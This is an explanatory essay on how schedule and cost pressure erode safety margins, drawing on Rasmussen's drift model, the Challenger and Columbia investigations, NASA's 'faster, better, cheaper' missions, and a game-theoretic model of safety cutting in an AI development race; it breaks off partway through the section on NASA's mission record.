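# Production pressure: how schedule and cost goals erode safety, from NASA to the AI race

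## What production pressure is and how it is thought to erode safety

Production pressure is pressure on an organisation to meet goals for output, schedule or cost. It can come from budgets, promises, customers or rivals. Safety researchers use the idea to explain why accidents happen even in organisations full of careful people. They argue that the pressure reduces the safety margin, the distance between how people run a system and the point at which it fails, although nobody decides to accept more danger. The best-known cases are NASA's losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and its "faster, better, cheaper" policy of 1992 to 1999, under which it flew many small, low-cost uncrewed missions on short schedules. Similar reasoning now appears in writing about the AI race, the competition among companies or states to be first with more capable AI, in which a competitor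 that spends time on safety can lose its position.

*Production Pressures*, a commentary on the US government patient-safety site PSNet, describes a hospital case in which an anaesthetist stepped in at the last minute because a colleague had called in sick and clinic staff were desperate to keep a scheduled electroconvulsive treatment. He took the wrong vial from the refrigerator, a mistake he had never made before and later blamed on being rushed and stressed. Staff had to sedate the patient further and ventilate by bag and mask, and it took about half an hour before they reversed the muscle paralysis. The patient came to no lasting harm, so the case was a near miss, an event that could have ended in failure but by chance did not. PSNet's definition of production pressure covers covert incentives as well as open ones, so the pressure can exist without anyone ordering staff to be careless.

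Organisations can also measure output more easily than the benefits of caution. A clinic can count the treatments it gave in a day, but not the patients whom a slower pace would have spared from harm. The aviation safety researcher Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, calls this a feedback imbalance. An early arrival is measurable and brings an immediate benefit, while the safety the crew gave up to achieve it is far harder to quantify. If the aircraft landed safely, the decision looks like a safe one. People who want to spend time on checks therefore have little evidence to weigh against a schedule. In a bad case, they must prove an action unsafe, when those who want to proceed should have to show that it is safe.

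### Drift

Repeated often enough, such trade-offs produce drift, the gradual movement of everyday practice toward the point of failure through many small and locally sensible changes. Dekker's example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after the trim system in its tail broke. On this aircraft a nut travelling along a screw, the jackscrew, tilts the horizontal tail, and without grease the thread wears away. The time allowed between greasings grew like this:

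| Year | Flight hours between greasings | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 | Manufacturer's first recommendation |
| 1985 | 700 | Job done at every second 350-hour check |
| 1987 | 1,000 | That check moved to every 500 hours |
| 1991 | 1,200 | Job now tied to another check, which moved from 125 to 150 hours |
| 1994 | 1,600 | The same check moved to 200 hours |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | Job set at every eight months, with no limit in hours |

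In 1987, 1991 and 1994 the greasing interval grew because planners had lengthened the general check that included greasing. The interval between inspections of thread wear also grew, from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550, and the regulator agreed. Technicians did not have to record the wear they measured, so nobody had a series of readings that could show a trend. The recovered jackscrew showed no evidence of adequate greasing at the last scheduled interval, and it may have flown more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. The last greasing was therefore missed or done badly, on top of the long approved interval, and the effects of the two cannot be separated in this case.

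### Rasmussen's model

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory, described the general mechanism behind such stories. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) presents it as a map in which each point is one way of doing a job. Rules and targets exclude some points but leave many open, and people choose among these by trying things out. Their practice shifts a little from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random Brownian motion of molecules in a gas.

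Three boundaries enclose the map. Work that crosses the boundary of economic failure costs more than the organisation can afford. Work that crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload demands more than people can or will do. The boundary of functionally acceptable performance is the one that matters for safety, because work that crosses it goes wrong, and an accident may follow if nobody can reverse the error.

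Two gradients give the random movement a direction. Managers create a cost gradient, which pushes practice away from economic failure. Workers discover an effort gradient as they learn which methods are easier, and it pushes practice away from overload. Both also push it toward the safety boundary. Workers tend to keep a shortcut that saves ten minutes and does no visible harm. *Transgressing the boundaries*, an essay on Rasmussen's diagram, points out that organisations generally don't reach the boundaries of economic failure and overload, because natural pressure drives them away. The model also implies that production pressure is only part of the problem, since the effort gradient would remain if managers stopped pushing.

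Safety campaigns create a counter-gradient, a push against the pressure that erodes safety. Rasmussen granted that they can maintain the safety margin, but only while the effort continues, because the opposing pressure is constant. That effort is hardest to sustain when nothing has gone wrong for a while and a campaign looks least necessary.

Rasmussen argued that backup protections can hide the erosion of safety. Designers of hazardous systems use defence in depth, which means several independent safeguards, any one of which should stop an accident. If a crew skips one safeguard, the others still hold and nothing visible happens, so the crew concludes that skipping it is harmless. Meanwhile, other people may be neglecting other safeguards for the same reason. How far one person can safely go then depends on which safeguards people in other departments have already neglected.

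Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable, while a transfer to a different harbour and time pressure had changed how the crew docked. The people who made these decisions were each trying to run one part of the business cheaply, and none of them could see the whole. Rasmussen concluded that in such a state an ordinary slip can trigger an accident, and that if someone had prevented that slip, another would very likely have triggered the accident later.

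Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would solve the problem, because people adapt to the extra room and use it up. He cited studies of anti-lock brakes in which drivers' behaviour offset the intended safety gain. An improvement can even make matters worse if it leaves less room to recover once people start to lose control. He preferred to identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them practise coping near it. He argued that working close to a known limit may be safer than relying on a large margin that shrinks unpredictably under pressure. The brake studies show people adapting to wider margins, but he offered no comparable trial of visible boundaries, so his preference for them rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

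Cook and Rasmussen (2005) added in *Going solid*, a later paper on hospitals, that efficiency drives can make a system move further when something small happens. They describe a hospital where every bed was full. Patient A could not leave the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. Patient B was still in recovery because patient C occupied the intensive care bed B needed. C was there because patient D occupied the ward bed C needed, and D was waiting for a relative to drive him home. The hospital ran in this state for about five weeks. Spare beds had once absorbed such delays, but without them a late car could hold up surgery. Production pressure can therefore make accidents more likely in two ways, by moving practice toward the boundary and by removing the slack that kept its movements small.

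System dynamics modellers have since turned Rasmussen's diagram into a computer simulation of how pressure for better performance affects a safety system over time. In a range of scenarios, the simulated organisation drifts into operating at very high risk, much as Rasmussen described. This shows that his account is internally consistent and that the forces he named are enough to produce drift. Researchers can also use the simulation to try out remedies. But because the modellers built the equations from his theory, reproducing the drift does not test whether real hospitals or space agencies work that way.

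### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch Challenger, described how people's beliefs change alongside the drift in their behavior. In the process she called normalization of deviance, people come to accept a departure from the expected standard as normal because nothing bad has followed.

Drift and normalization of deviance often occur together and are easy to confuse. Drift is a change in how work is done, as when an airline that greased a part every 1,000 hours begins to grease it every 1,200. Normalization of deviance is a change in how people interpret warnings, as when an inspector sees wear that the design did not predict, sees it again on the next aircraft, and begins to classify it as normal. Work can drift when there are no warning signs to explain away, and engineers can stop being alarmed by an anomaly without changing how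 they work. Schedules and logs can document drift, whereas evidence of normalization comes from what people wrote and said about an anomaly when it appeared.

In their hospital paper, Cook and Rasmussen describe how the two reinforce each other. They argue that organisations set a working limit some way inside the true boundary. Pressure tempts people to cross that limit, and usually no accident results. The organisation can treat this as a warning or as a sign that the limit was too strict. If it keeps deciding that the limit was too strict, the limit moves outward and former violations become routine. Dekker noticed the same pattern at Alaska Airlines. Before 1985, failing to inspect the jackscrew within 2,500 hours could have counted as an incident. By 1996, the approved interval was far longer, so exceeding 2,500 hours was no longer reportable.

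### Pressure between rivals

So far the pressure has acted on one organisation at a time. Rivalry adds a loop, because one competitor's haste gives the others a reason to hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this mathematically for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The closest present-day counterparts of those teams are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. The model has four ingredients:

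- **Capability** is a team's skill at building AI. Each team's value falls at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill decides the race; when it is small, risk-taking does.
- **Safety level** runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). It is also the probability that the winner's AI succeeds instead of causing a disaster.
- **Enmity** is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. At enmity 0 it does not care who wins. At enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
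- **Information** is what the teams know about capabilities when they choose their safety levels: nothing, only their own (private information), or everyone's (public information).

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

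Suppose two teams have public information, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5. To overtake, the trailing team must set its safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.6, the trailing team can win with a safety level just under 0.4. Success is worth 1 and disaster 0, so winning is worth almost 0.4 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.3, which is the leader's 0.6 chance of success times the 0.5 that the leader's success is worth to the loser. The trailing team therefore overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, overtaking is worth just under 0.2 and staying behind is worth 0.2, so the trailing team has no reason to overtake. The leader's best choice is therefore 0.4, the highest safety level at which its rival won't overtake.

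In general, the balance falls where safety minus the lead equals safety times (1 minus enmity), so the leader's safety is the lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. This matches the paper's formula. If enmity rises to 1, the same lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of only 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, though neither team has become less skilful.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. When information is public, this happens because more entrants typically mean a smaller gap between first and second place. With enmity and μ both set to 1, the paper's formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. But when information is private, only teams that know they are weak cut corners. If skill also matters a great deal, extra entrants lower the risk by making a weak team less likely to win.

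Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest in their model. With two teams, enmity 1 and μ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everything is public. In the abstract they generalise this to a claim that more knowledge means more danger, but in the body of the paper they note that public information can be safer than private when enmity is low. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, for instance, the chance of disaster is 50% with no information, 78% with private and 67% with public.

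These percentages are results from a model, not forecasts. The model assumes a single prize, a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, and teams that know the odds of disaster. The last assumption is the biggest difference from Rasmussen's account, in which workers and managers mostly cannot see what they are giving up. If people drift because they cannot see the boundary, showing it to them should help. Teams in the race model already know the danger and cut safety anyway, so Armstrong and colleagues look instead to trust between teams, joint projects and agreements.

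### Why the drift theory is hard to test

The modellers chose a number for the risk in the race model, but the position of the safety boundary in a real organisation is uncertain. Cook and Rasmussen concede that "only accidents provide unambiguous information" about it. This uncertainty is the main weakness of the drift theory. Unless someone locates the boundary beforehand, the theory fits whether or not a company under heavy pressure has an accident. It can explain an accident as practice drifting across the boundary, and the lack of one as practice not yet having drifted far enough.

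Much of the supporting evidence also starts from disasters. Rasmussen drew on court reports about Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, which cannot show how many firms under similar pressure stayed safe. Counting small incidents may not fill the gap. Dekker argues that in very safe industries, accidents follow normal work rather than reportable incidents. The problem is easier in power and process plants, where, Rasmussen noted, engineers can work out many of the conditions for safe operation in advance. He called doing this for less structured work an open research problem.

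Whether the movement in Rasmussen's diagram can be measured is still an open question. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, observes that the diagram specifies no variables, units of movement or measurable boundaries, and tries to supply them for software. One measure is the share of requests that are retries, which can rescue a failed call but add load. Two test runs reached the same share, about 17% against a permitted 50%, but one had fallen to that level and the other had risen to it, a difference that a single reading would have missed. The method can therefore track movement toward a limit before anything breaks. However, the 50% limit was an administrative setting, and Krasnovsky has not yet established that service fails beyond it. The method also doesn't measure the organisational pressures that are supposed to drive the movement.

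## What the Challenger and Columbia investigations found

Accident investigators can read an organisation's internal mail and question its staff, so they can document the pressures that Krasnovsky's software measurements leave out. The investigations into NASA's two shuttle losses produced unusually full records of these pressures. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003. All seven people aboard each shuttle died.

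### Challenger's flight rate and its O-rings

The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger accident, compared NASA's planned flight rate with its actual one in its 1986 report. One early plan called for a flight every week, and in 1985 NASA was still projecting 24 flights a year by 1990. It had flown two in 1981, three in 1982, four in 1983, five in 1984 and nine in 1985, and it had scheduled 15 for 1986. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the commission found that the rising flight rate compressed training schedules, left spare parts short and drew resources toward near-term problems.

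Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint between segments. Hot gas was not supposed to damage either ring, but it damaged one on the shuttle's second flight.

| Launch | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA and Thiokol accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring | They blamed holes in the protective putty and changed how crews applied it |
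| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Tests suggested that a ring could lose more rubber and still seal |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed the primary ring in two joints, after the coldest launch so far (53°F, or 12°C) | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | Gas had burned through a primary ring and eroded the secondary | NASA imposed a formal constraint on launching, then waived it for each later flight |

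In late 1982, NASA stopped classifying the secondary O-ring as a dependable backup because it might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure, but many engineers and managers continued to rely on it.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that nobody had designed the rings to erode, so erosion was a warning and could not be evidence of safety. He also suggested how production pressure could cause normalization of deviance, in a passage that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes. When engineering work cannot keep up with the launch dates, people alter the certification criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, so that flights can still go on time.

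### The teleconference of 27 January

Forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing the night before Challenger's launch. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. That evening they spoke by phone with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters.

1. At about 8.45 pm Eastern time, Thiokol's seal specialists Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson presented their evidence from Utah. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.
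2. Marshall's managers attacked the evidence. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said that the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against it.
3. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then polled only the managers and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
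4. Thiokol came back and recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.
5. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so an executive in Utah signed it. McDonald kept arguing for a delay. Marshall's managers did not tell the officials who gave final approval that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

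### The dispute over what the pressure did

The Rogers Commission found that NASA had required its contractor, Thiokol, "to prove that it was not safe to launch", as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes it, which reversed the burden of proof. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way at Marshall's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. It relied largely on testimony from people who were on the call. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but this time had to prove that it was not. He said he recognised the change only some days later.

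In *Investigation of the Challenger Accident*, the House Committee on Science and Technology (1986) agreed with the commission that pressure to meet the planned flight rate had harmed attitudes to safety, and accepted that Congress had helped create that pressure. But it disputed the commission's emphasis on poor communication. It thought senior people at NASA and Thiokol had known about the problems with the joint for years and had made poor technical decisions about it. Two facts support this view. Marshall and Thiokol had described the erosion to NASA headquarters in August 1985. And on the night before the launch, the engineers looked for a link with temperature by comparing only the flights with ring damage. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches with rings at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Thiokol already had these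 figures, which would have strengthened its case against launching.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan (1996) concluded after years in the archives that managers had followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to a schedule. They took each case of O-ring damage through the formal reviews, and waivers were a legitimate part of the procedure. Schedule and cost had shaped what everyone regarded as normal engineering long before the teleconference, so nobody had to choose consciously between safety and the launch date. Her strongest evidence is the paperwork from 1981 to 1985. The commission's finding that no system obliged managers to report launch constraints to every level above them also supports her account.

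The engineers described something more deliberate. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing that the company could lose a flight and its crew unless it set up a team to fix the joint. That October a colleague complained in a memo that the resulting task force was constantly being delayed. Boisjoly told the commission that the people on the call were determined to launch. In his memoir *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), McDonald portrays the managers as overriding a clear engineering judgement under pressure from a customer whose contract they needed. The memos show that Thiokol was warned and was slow to act, but the two men's accounts of the managers' motives rest mainly on their own recollections.

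Vaughan and the engineers disagree most sharply about whether Marshall's behaviour the night before the launch was ordinary. She points out that its managers routinely questioned contractors aggressively and that Thiokol's data were inconsistent. Boisjoly, McDonald and Lund reply that Marshall normally pressed contractors for reasons not to fly, the opposite of what it did that night. If they are right, rule-following explains why managers accepted O-ring erosion for years better than it explains the last few hours before the launch.

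### Columbia's budget and the Node 2 date

By the 1990s cost had become the main source of pressure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board calculated that the shuttle programme's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole. One reason was that in 1994 the White House budget office decided that any overrun on the International Space Station must come out of the human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002.

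The board declined to say outright that the cuts had made the shuttle unsafe. It noted that a 1994 analysis had called the early cuts a healthy tightening, but it judged that by 2003 the programme was operating "too close to too many margins". Three camera sites might have recorded the debris that hit Columbia's wing, but one lost track of the shuttle, one had a badly maintained lens that was out of focus, and one captured only the top of the wing. The board linked this decline in tracking to cuts in budgets and camera staff.

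A fixed date added to the strain. In 2001 the White House and Congress in effect put NASA on probation. If it could not control the station's costs and schedule, they would halt construction at a reduced design called "core complete". The last American part of that design was Node 2, a connecting module, and planners set its launch for 19 February 2004. Managers thought the date realistic when they chose it, but delays then used up the spare time. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to fly ten missions in under 16 months to meet it. That December, programme managers told NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, that the launch would most probably fall between 19 March and 19 April, but they kept the February target. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. Employees found the screensaver funny because they thought nobody could meet the date.

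Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quotes Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Columbia board, as saying that every manager told the board there was no schedule pressure, while every worker reported a lot of it. Gehman called this "a complete miscommunication as to what the truth was".

The board sided with the workers, and its evidence went beyond their testimony. Before the accident, slides about the days left before Node 2 typically took up more than half of the programme managers' monthly briefing to O'Keefe. The managers may still have been sincere. Workers told the board that NASA praised people who found an extra day in the schedule and that nobody wanted to be the one to say a date was impossible, so those at the top would have heard little about the strain.

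### How foam strikes became a maintenance matter

The shuttle's external fuel tank had insulating foam, and the original specifications did not allow it to shed debris. It shed debris from the first flight onward, and after that flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 of the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. The largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, where the tank joined the orbiter. When the ramp first lost foam, in 1983, NASA classified the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which staff had to resolve before the next launch. They closed the anomaly by reporting that they had repaired the tiles, but did not address why the foam had come off.

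The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how the labels for foam loss changed over time. Around 1990, reviewers began to call it a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In 1992 one office called a strike an "accepted risk", which implies some danger, while another called the same strike "not a safety-of-flight issue". By 1993 foam strikes were labelled "in-family", meaning within past experience. The clearest warning in those years came in 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie underneath, and the commander later said that without it the heat of re-entry might have burned through.

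In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, the ramp shed a large piece of foam that struck a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging an anomaly. Managers refused, the first time they had done so after a known foam loss from the ramp. They asked instead for a study due after the next launch, and later let the deadline slip past Columbia's flight. At the next flight review, they heard that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and, falsely, that the ramp's design had not changed. A safety office report put the chance of no foam loss from that area at 99 percent. The board later found losses there on about 10 percent of the flights with usable pictures.

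The board offered two reasons for the refusal. Years of safe landings had led managers to stop seeing foam as a danger. A delay beyond early December would also have kept a station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and made the Node 2 date impossible to meet. The minutes and slides establish the first reason quite well. The board inferred the second from timing, and wrote only that the schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision.

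### The requests for images

Foam from the same ramp hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. Analysts saw it on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reconstructed three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the Defense Department might have supplied:

- **17 January:** the head of the photo analysis group asked a shuttle manager at the launch site.
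- **21 January:** a contractor's manager, acting for engineers on the team assessing the damage, telephoned the head of shuttle systems integration.
- **21 January:** Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired that team, e-mailed the engineering directorate, which was outside the mission's chain of command.

On 21 January the head of systems integration called the Defense Department to ask what getting pictures would involve. On 22 January the shuttle manager at the launch site asked the military to start planning for them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. None of them knew of one, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had not asked the engineers assessing the damage. The engineers then heard that they would get pictures only if they could show a "mandatory need",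 which they could not do without the pictures. The board concluded that managers had again required engineers to prove that the situation was unsafe.

Without images, the team relied on Crater, a computer model that its developers had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted this because it usually overestimated damage. On 24 January a manager told Ham's team that the engineers' work showed no danger to the flight. He mentioned that much was uncertain, and nobody asked a technical question about it.

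This record contains evidence of schedule pressure, but also of other explanations. Ham worried that turning the shuttle for a photograph would interrupt its experiments. Most of her questions about the foam concerned the next flight, whose launch would be delayed if the earlier reasoning about foam was bad. In an e-mail she called that reasoning "lousy". But she and other managers also believed that foam could not seriously damage the orbiter and that nothing could be done if it had. Those beliefs would have given them little reason to want a photograph even without a deadline.

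### A safety authority outside the schedule

Both investigations concluded that safety decisions should be made by people who were not responsible for meeting launch dates. The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office but, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found, did not give it that authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. Cuts and outsourcing then weakened the safety system further. In 2000 a review team urged NASA to make its safety organisation an independent overseer again and not just a "safety auditor".

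The Columbia accident showed that the office had little power. At the flight review in October 2002, NASA's head of safety questioned the claim that foam was not a safety issue. The participants changed the label to "accepted risk" and approved the flight. During Columbia's mission, a colleague asked him about getting images of the shuttle, and he deferred to the shuttle managers. He took part in the review and had direct access to the administrator, but he was not in charge of the decision.

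The Columbia board therefore went beyond strengthening the same office. Its summary, reprinted in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), calls for an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's specifications and any waivers to them, and a safety organisation with line authority at every level. Control over waivers matters most in light of the two accidents, because NASA had accepted both eroded O-rings and falling foam one exception at a time, and the people who granted the exceptions were also responsible for delivering launches. The accidents don't show whether the remedy works, because NASA had not tried it before either of them.

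### What investigations can and cannot establish

The two inquiries could establish who knew what and when because they had dated charts, logs and e-mails. They could also demonstrate the physical mechanism of each accident and test some alternative courses of action. At the Columbia board's request, NASA worked out that if a spacewalk had revealed the damage by the fifth day, crews working around the clock could have launched Atlantis by 10 February, five days before Columbia lost the ability to clean its air. The board called such a rescue challenging but feasible.

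Nobody could test how much schedule pressure contributed, since there was no NASA with the same shuttle and no deadline to compare it with, and the Columbia board was inconsistent about its effect. The board wrote in one passage that the high-pressure environment "unquestionably affected Columbia", but its formal finding was that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions. The shuttle was also dangerous in itself. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, calculated that if the shuttle was 98 percent reliable, NASA had an even chance of losing one within 34 flights. NASA lost two in 113, a success rate of just over 98 percent, so a crew might have died even under a generous schedule. But that rate reflects the shuttle as NASA actually ran it, including any effect of schedule pressure, so it can't show how much of the risk came from the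 shuttle itself.

Knowing the outcome also distorts how people read the evidence. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told different groups different outcomes. The students tended to rate the outcome they had been given as more likely, even when he asked them to judge as if they did not know it. The Columbia board listed eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, which look obvious in a list. But at the management meeting of 21 January, the foam came up after the orbiter's excess weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera.

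Hindsight cannot explain the alarm in Boisjoly's memo and Rocha's e-mails, because both men wrote before the accidents. But it can still affect which documents investigators choose to quote. The Columbia investigators examined more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary reprinted by the House Committee on Science, and they already knew that foam had destroyed the shuttle. They would have been unlikely to quote an equally worried memo about a part that never failed.

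## What NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions show

Accident reports also leave out the hurried projects that ended well, so they cannot show how often organisations under the same pressure succeed. Sandman (2014), in *Interpreting Near Misses*, gives the example of a tank that has exploded. People will almost always find near misses in its past, but they cannot tell whether these were real warnings unless they also count the near misses at tanks that did not explode.

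NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" (FBC) missions are a partial answer to this objection. NASA put a whole group of uncrewed projects under cost and schedule pressure, and the record includes the ones that succeeded. Daniel Goldin, who had become NASA's administrator about two months earlier, set out the idea in a May 1992 speech at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), NASA's centre for deep-space exploration. He asked the staff to do everything better, faster and cheaper "without compromising safety".

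Ward (2010), in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*, counts 16 FBC missions: five to Mars, one to the Moon, two to comets and asteroids, three space telescopes, four Earth satellites and a test of an ion engine. Nine of the first ten succeeded, but four out of five failed in 1999. In total, ten missions succeeded and six failed, including one failure that Ward places in neither the first ten nor the 1999 group.

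One of the successes, the asteroid probe NEAR, went from funding to launch in 27 months and cost $122 million against an estimate of $200 million. It returned ten times the expected data and then landed on the asteroid Eros, although it was not designed to land. Missions could succeed with tight budgets and deadlines, so it is more useful to ask how the FBC missions that succeeded differed from those that failed.

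### Pathfinder and Mars '98

After NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in late 1999, Goldin commissioned a team under Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, to find out. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) covers JPL's six deep-space FBC missions, three of which had failed. It compares the cost of Mars Pathfinder, which landed a rover in July 1997, with that of Mars '98, a single project that built both Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander. The figures exclude launch and operations:

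| Development cost (millions of 1999 dollars) | Pathfinder | Mars '98 (two spacecraft) |
|---|---|---|
| Building the spacecraft | 134 | 133 |
| Scientific instruments and related work | 14 | 37 |
| Rover | 25 | – |
| Managing the project | 11 | 5 |
| Mission engineering and preparing for operations | 10 | 6 |
| Everything else | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 196 | 188 |

Mars '98 spent slightly less than Pathfinder but built twice as many spacecraft, carrying about three times as much science. It spent $11 million on management and mission engineering, about half of Pathfinder's $21 million. After allowing for what Mars '98's two spacecraft could share, the team judged that the project had been underfunded by at least 30 percent. The team made this judgement after it knew which missions had failed, but the projects had spent the money before anyone knew the outcome.

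The team drew a diagram to explain what happens to a project with so little room. A manager in trouble can normally ask for more time or money, drop some of the science or switch to a bigger rocket. The managers of Mars '98 had almost none of these options:

- **Schedule:** opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every two years.
- **Cost:** JPL's managers believed that they could not ask for more money. Lockheed Martin, which built both spacecraft, had offered an aggressively low price.
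- **Science:** the goals were fixed, and those of the lander grew.
- **Launch vehicle:** this was also fixed, with only some relief.

The team concluded that the "only variable was risk". Risk rose as people skipped checks they lacked the time or staff to do, and nobody at JPL set a level of risk as they set a budget. Some of the pressure may have been imagined, since the team described the mandates from NASA headquarters as "perceived". JPL and Lockheed Martin had also accepted the goals partly because they were worried about losing business, a motive the Rogers Commission had found at Thiokol.

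### From pressure to loss

Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars on 23 September 1999. Lockheed Martin had supplied navigation data in English units, although the specification called for metric. The resulting error sent the spacecraft into the atmosphere instead of orbit.

Engineers can mix up units on a well-funded project too, but here pressure had weakened the steps that should have caught the mistake. Software testing was inadequate. To save money, JPL had given the flight to a separate operations group, whereas on most projects one manager stayed responsible from design to the end of the mission. That group was running four spacecraft at once with limited resources, and its navigators did not understand this one well. They noticed navigation anomalies during the cruise to Mars but did not investigate them enough to find the cause. They were also poorly prepared to use a last opportunity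 to correct the course.

Mars Polar Lander was due to land on 3 December 1999 and probably crashed because its engines shut down too early. When its legs unfolded at a height of 4.8 kilometres, the movement could make the touchdown sensors give a false signal. About 70 seconds later, at 40 metres, the software began to check the sensors. It had no protection against false signals, so it would have treated a false signal as a landing and switched off the engines. Engineers had run a system test that might have exposed the flaw, but the sensors were wired incorrectly at the time, and they did not repeat the test with the correct wiring.

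NASA's assessment team traced the poor testing to the schedule, which was already aggressive and became tighter when Lockheed Martin failed to assign enough staff early on. The lander also sent no data during its descent, which the team listed among the shortcuts taken under pressure. The skipped test is documented, but without descent data, the early shutdown is only the most probable cause of the loss. The lander may have failed earlier.

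The Young team called inadequate funding the dominant problem, but a separate board that investigated the orbiter gave less weight to money. In its second report, which NASA (2000) issued a day before the Young team's, the board accepted that cuts in funds and staff had added risk. But it considered it more important that the project had not added enough discipline to make up for them. If the board was right, a better-run project might have survived on the same budget. The two explanations overlap, though, because reviews and tests need people and Mars '98 had too few.

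Deep Space 1 tested 12 new technologies, including an ion engine. It had an inexperienced project manager and a complicated funding structure, and NASA had added science requirements to what was meant to be a technology mission. Development went badly at first. But unlike most planetary missions, it had a flexible launch date. Managers delayed the launch by several months and reduced the mission's scope, JPL brought in expertise from the rest of the laboratory, and the mission succeeded. Because these changes were made together, the effect of the later launch can't be separated from that of the others. Pathfinder also succeeded, with adequate margins, under the usual constraints of a Mars mission.

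MacCormack (2004) points out in *Management Lessons from Mars* that NASA did not hold detailed post-mortems on its successful missions. Pathfinder's team may have made as many mistakes as Polar Lander's without anyone finding out, which makes all these comparisons less reliable. Young's team did review Pathfinder, but it covered six missions in about four weeks of fact-finding and had no Pathfinder crash to trace to its causes. Its praise for Pathfinder's management is therefore weaker evidence than its cost figures.

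### The case for the policy

Young's team endorsed FBC "if properly applied" and argued that NASA could not afford its ambitions any other way. It accepted the extra risk of trying new technology or pursuing valuable science, but not the risk from incomplete testing or from goals that the budget could not cover. It also reported that new technology had caused none of the failures, although it did not know why one of the three missions, Deep Space 2, had failed.

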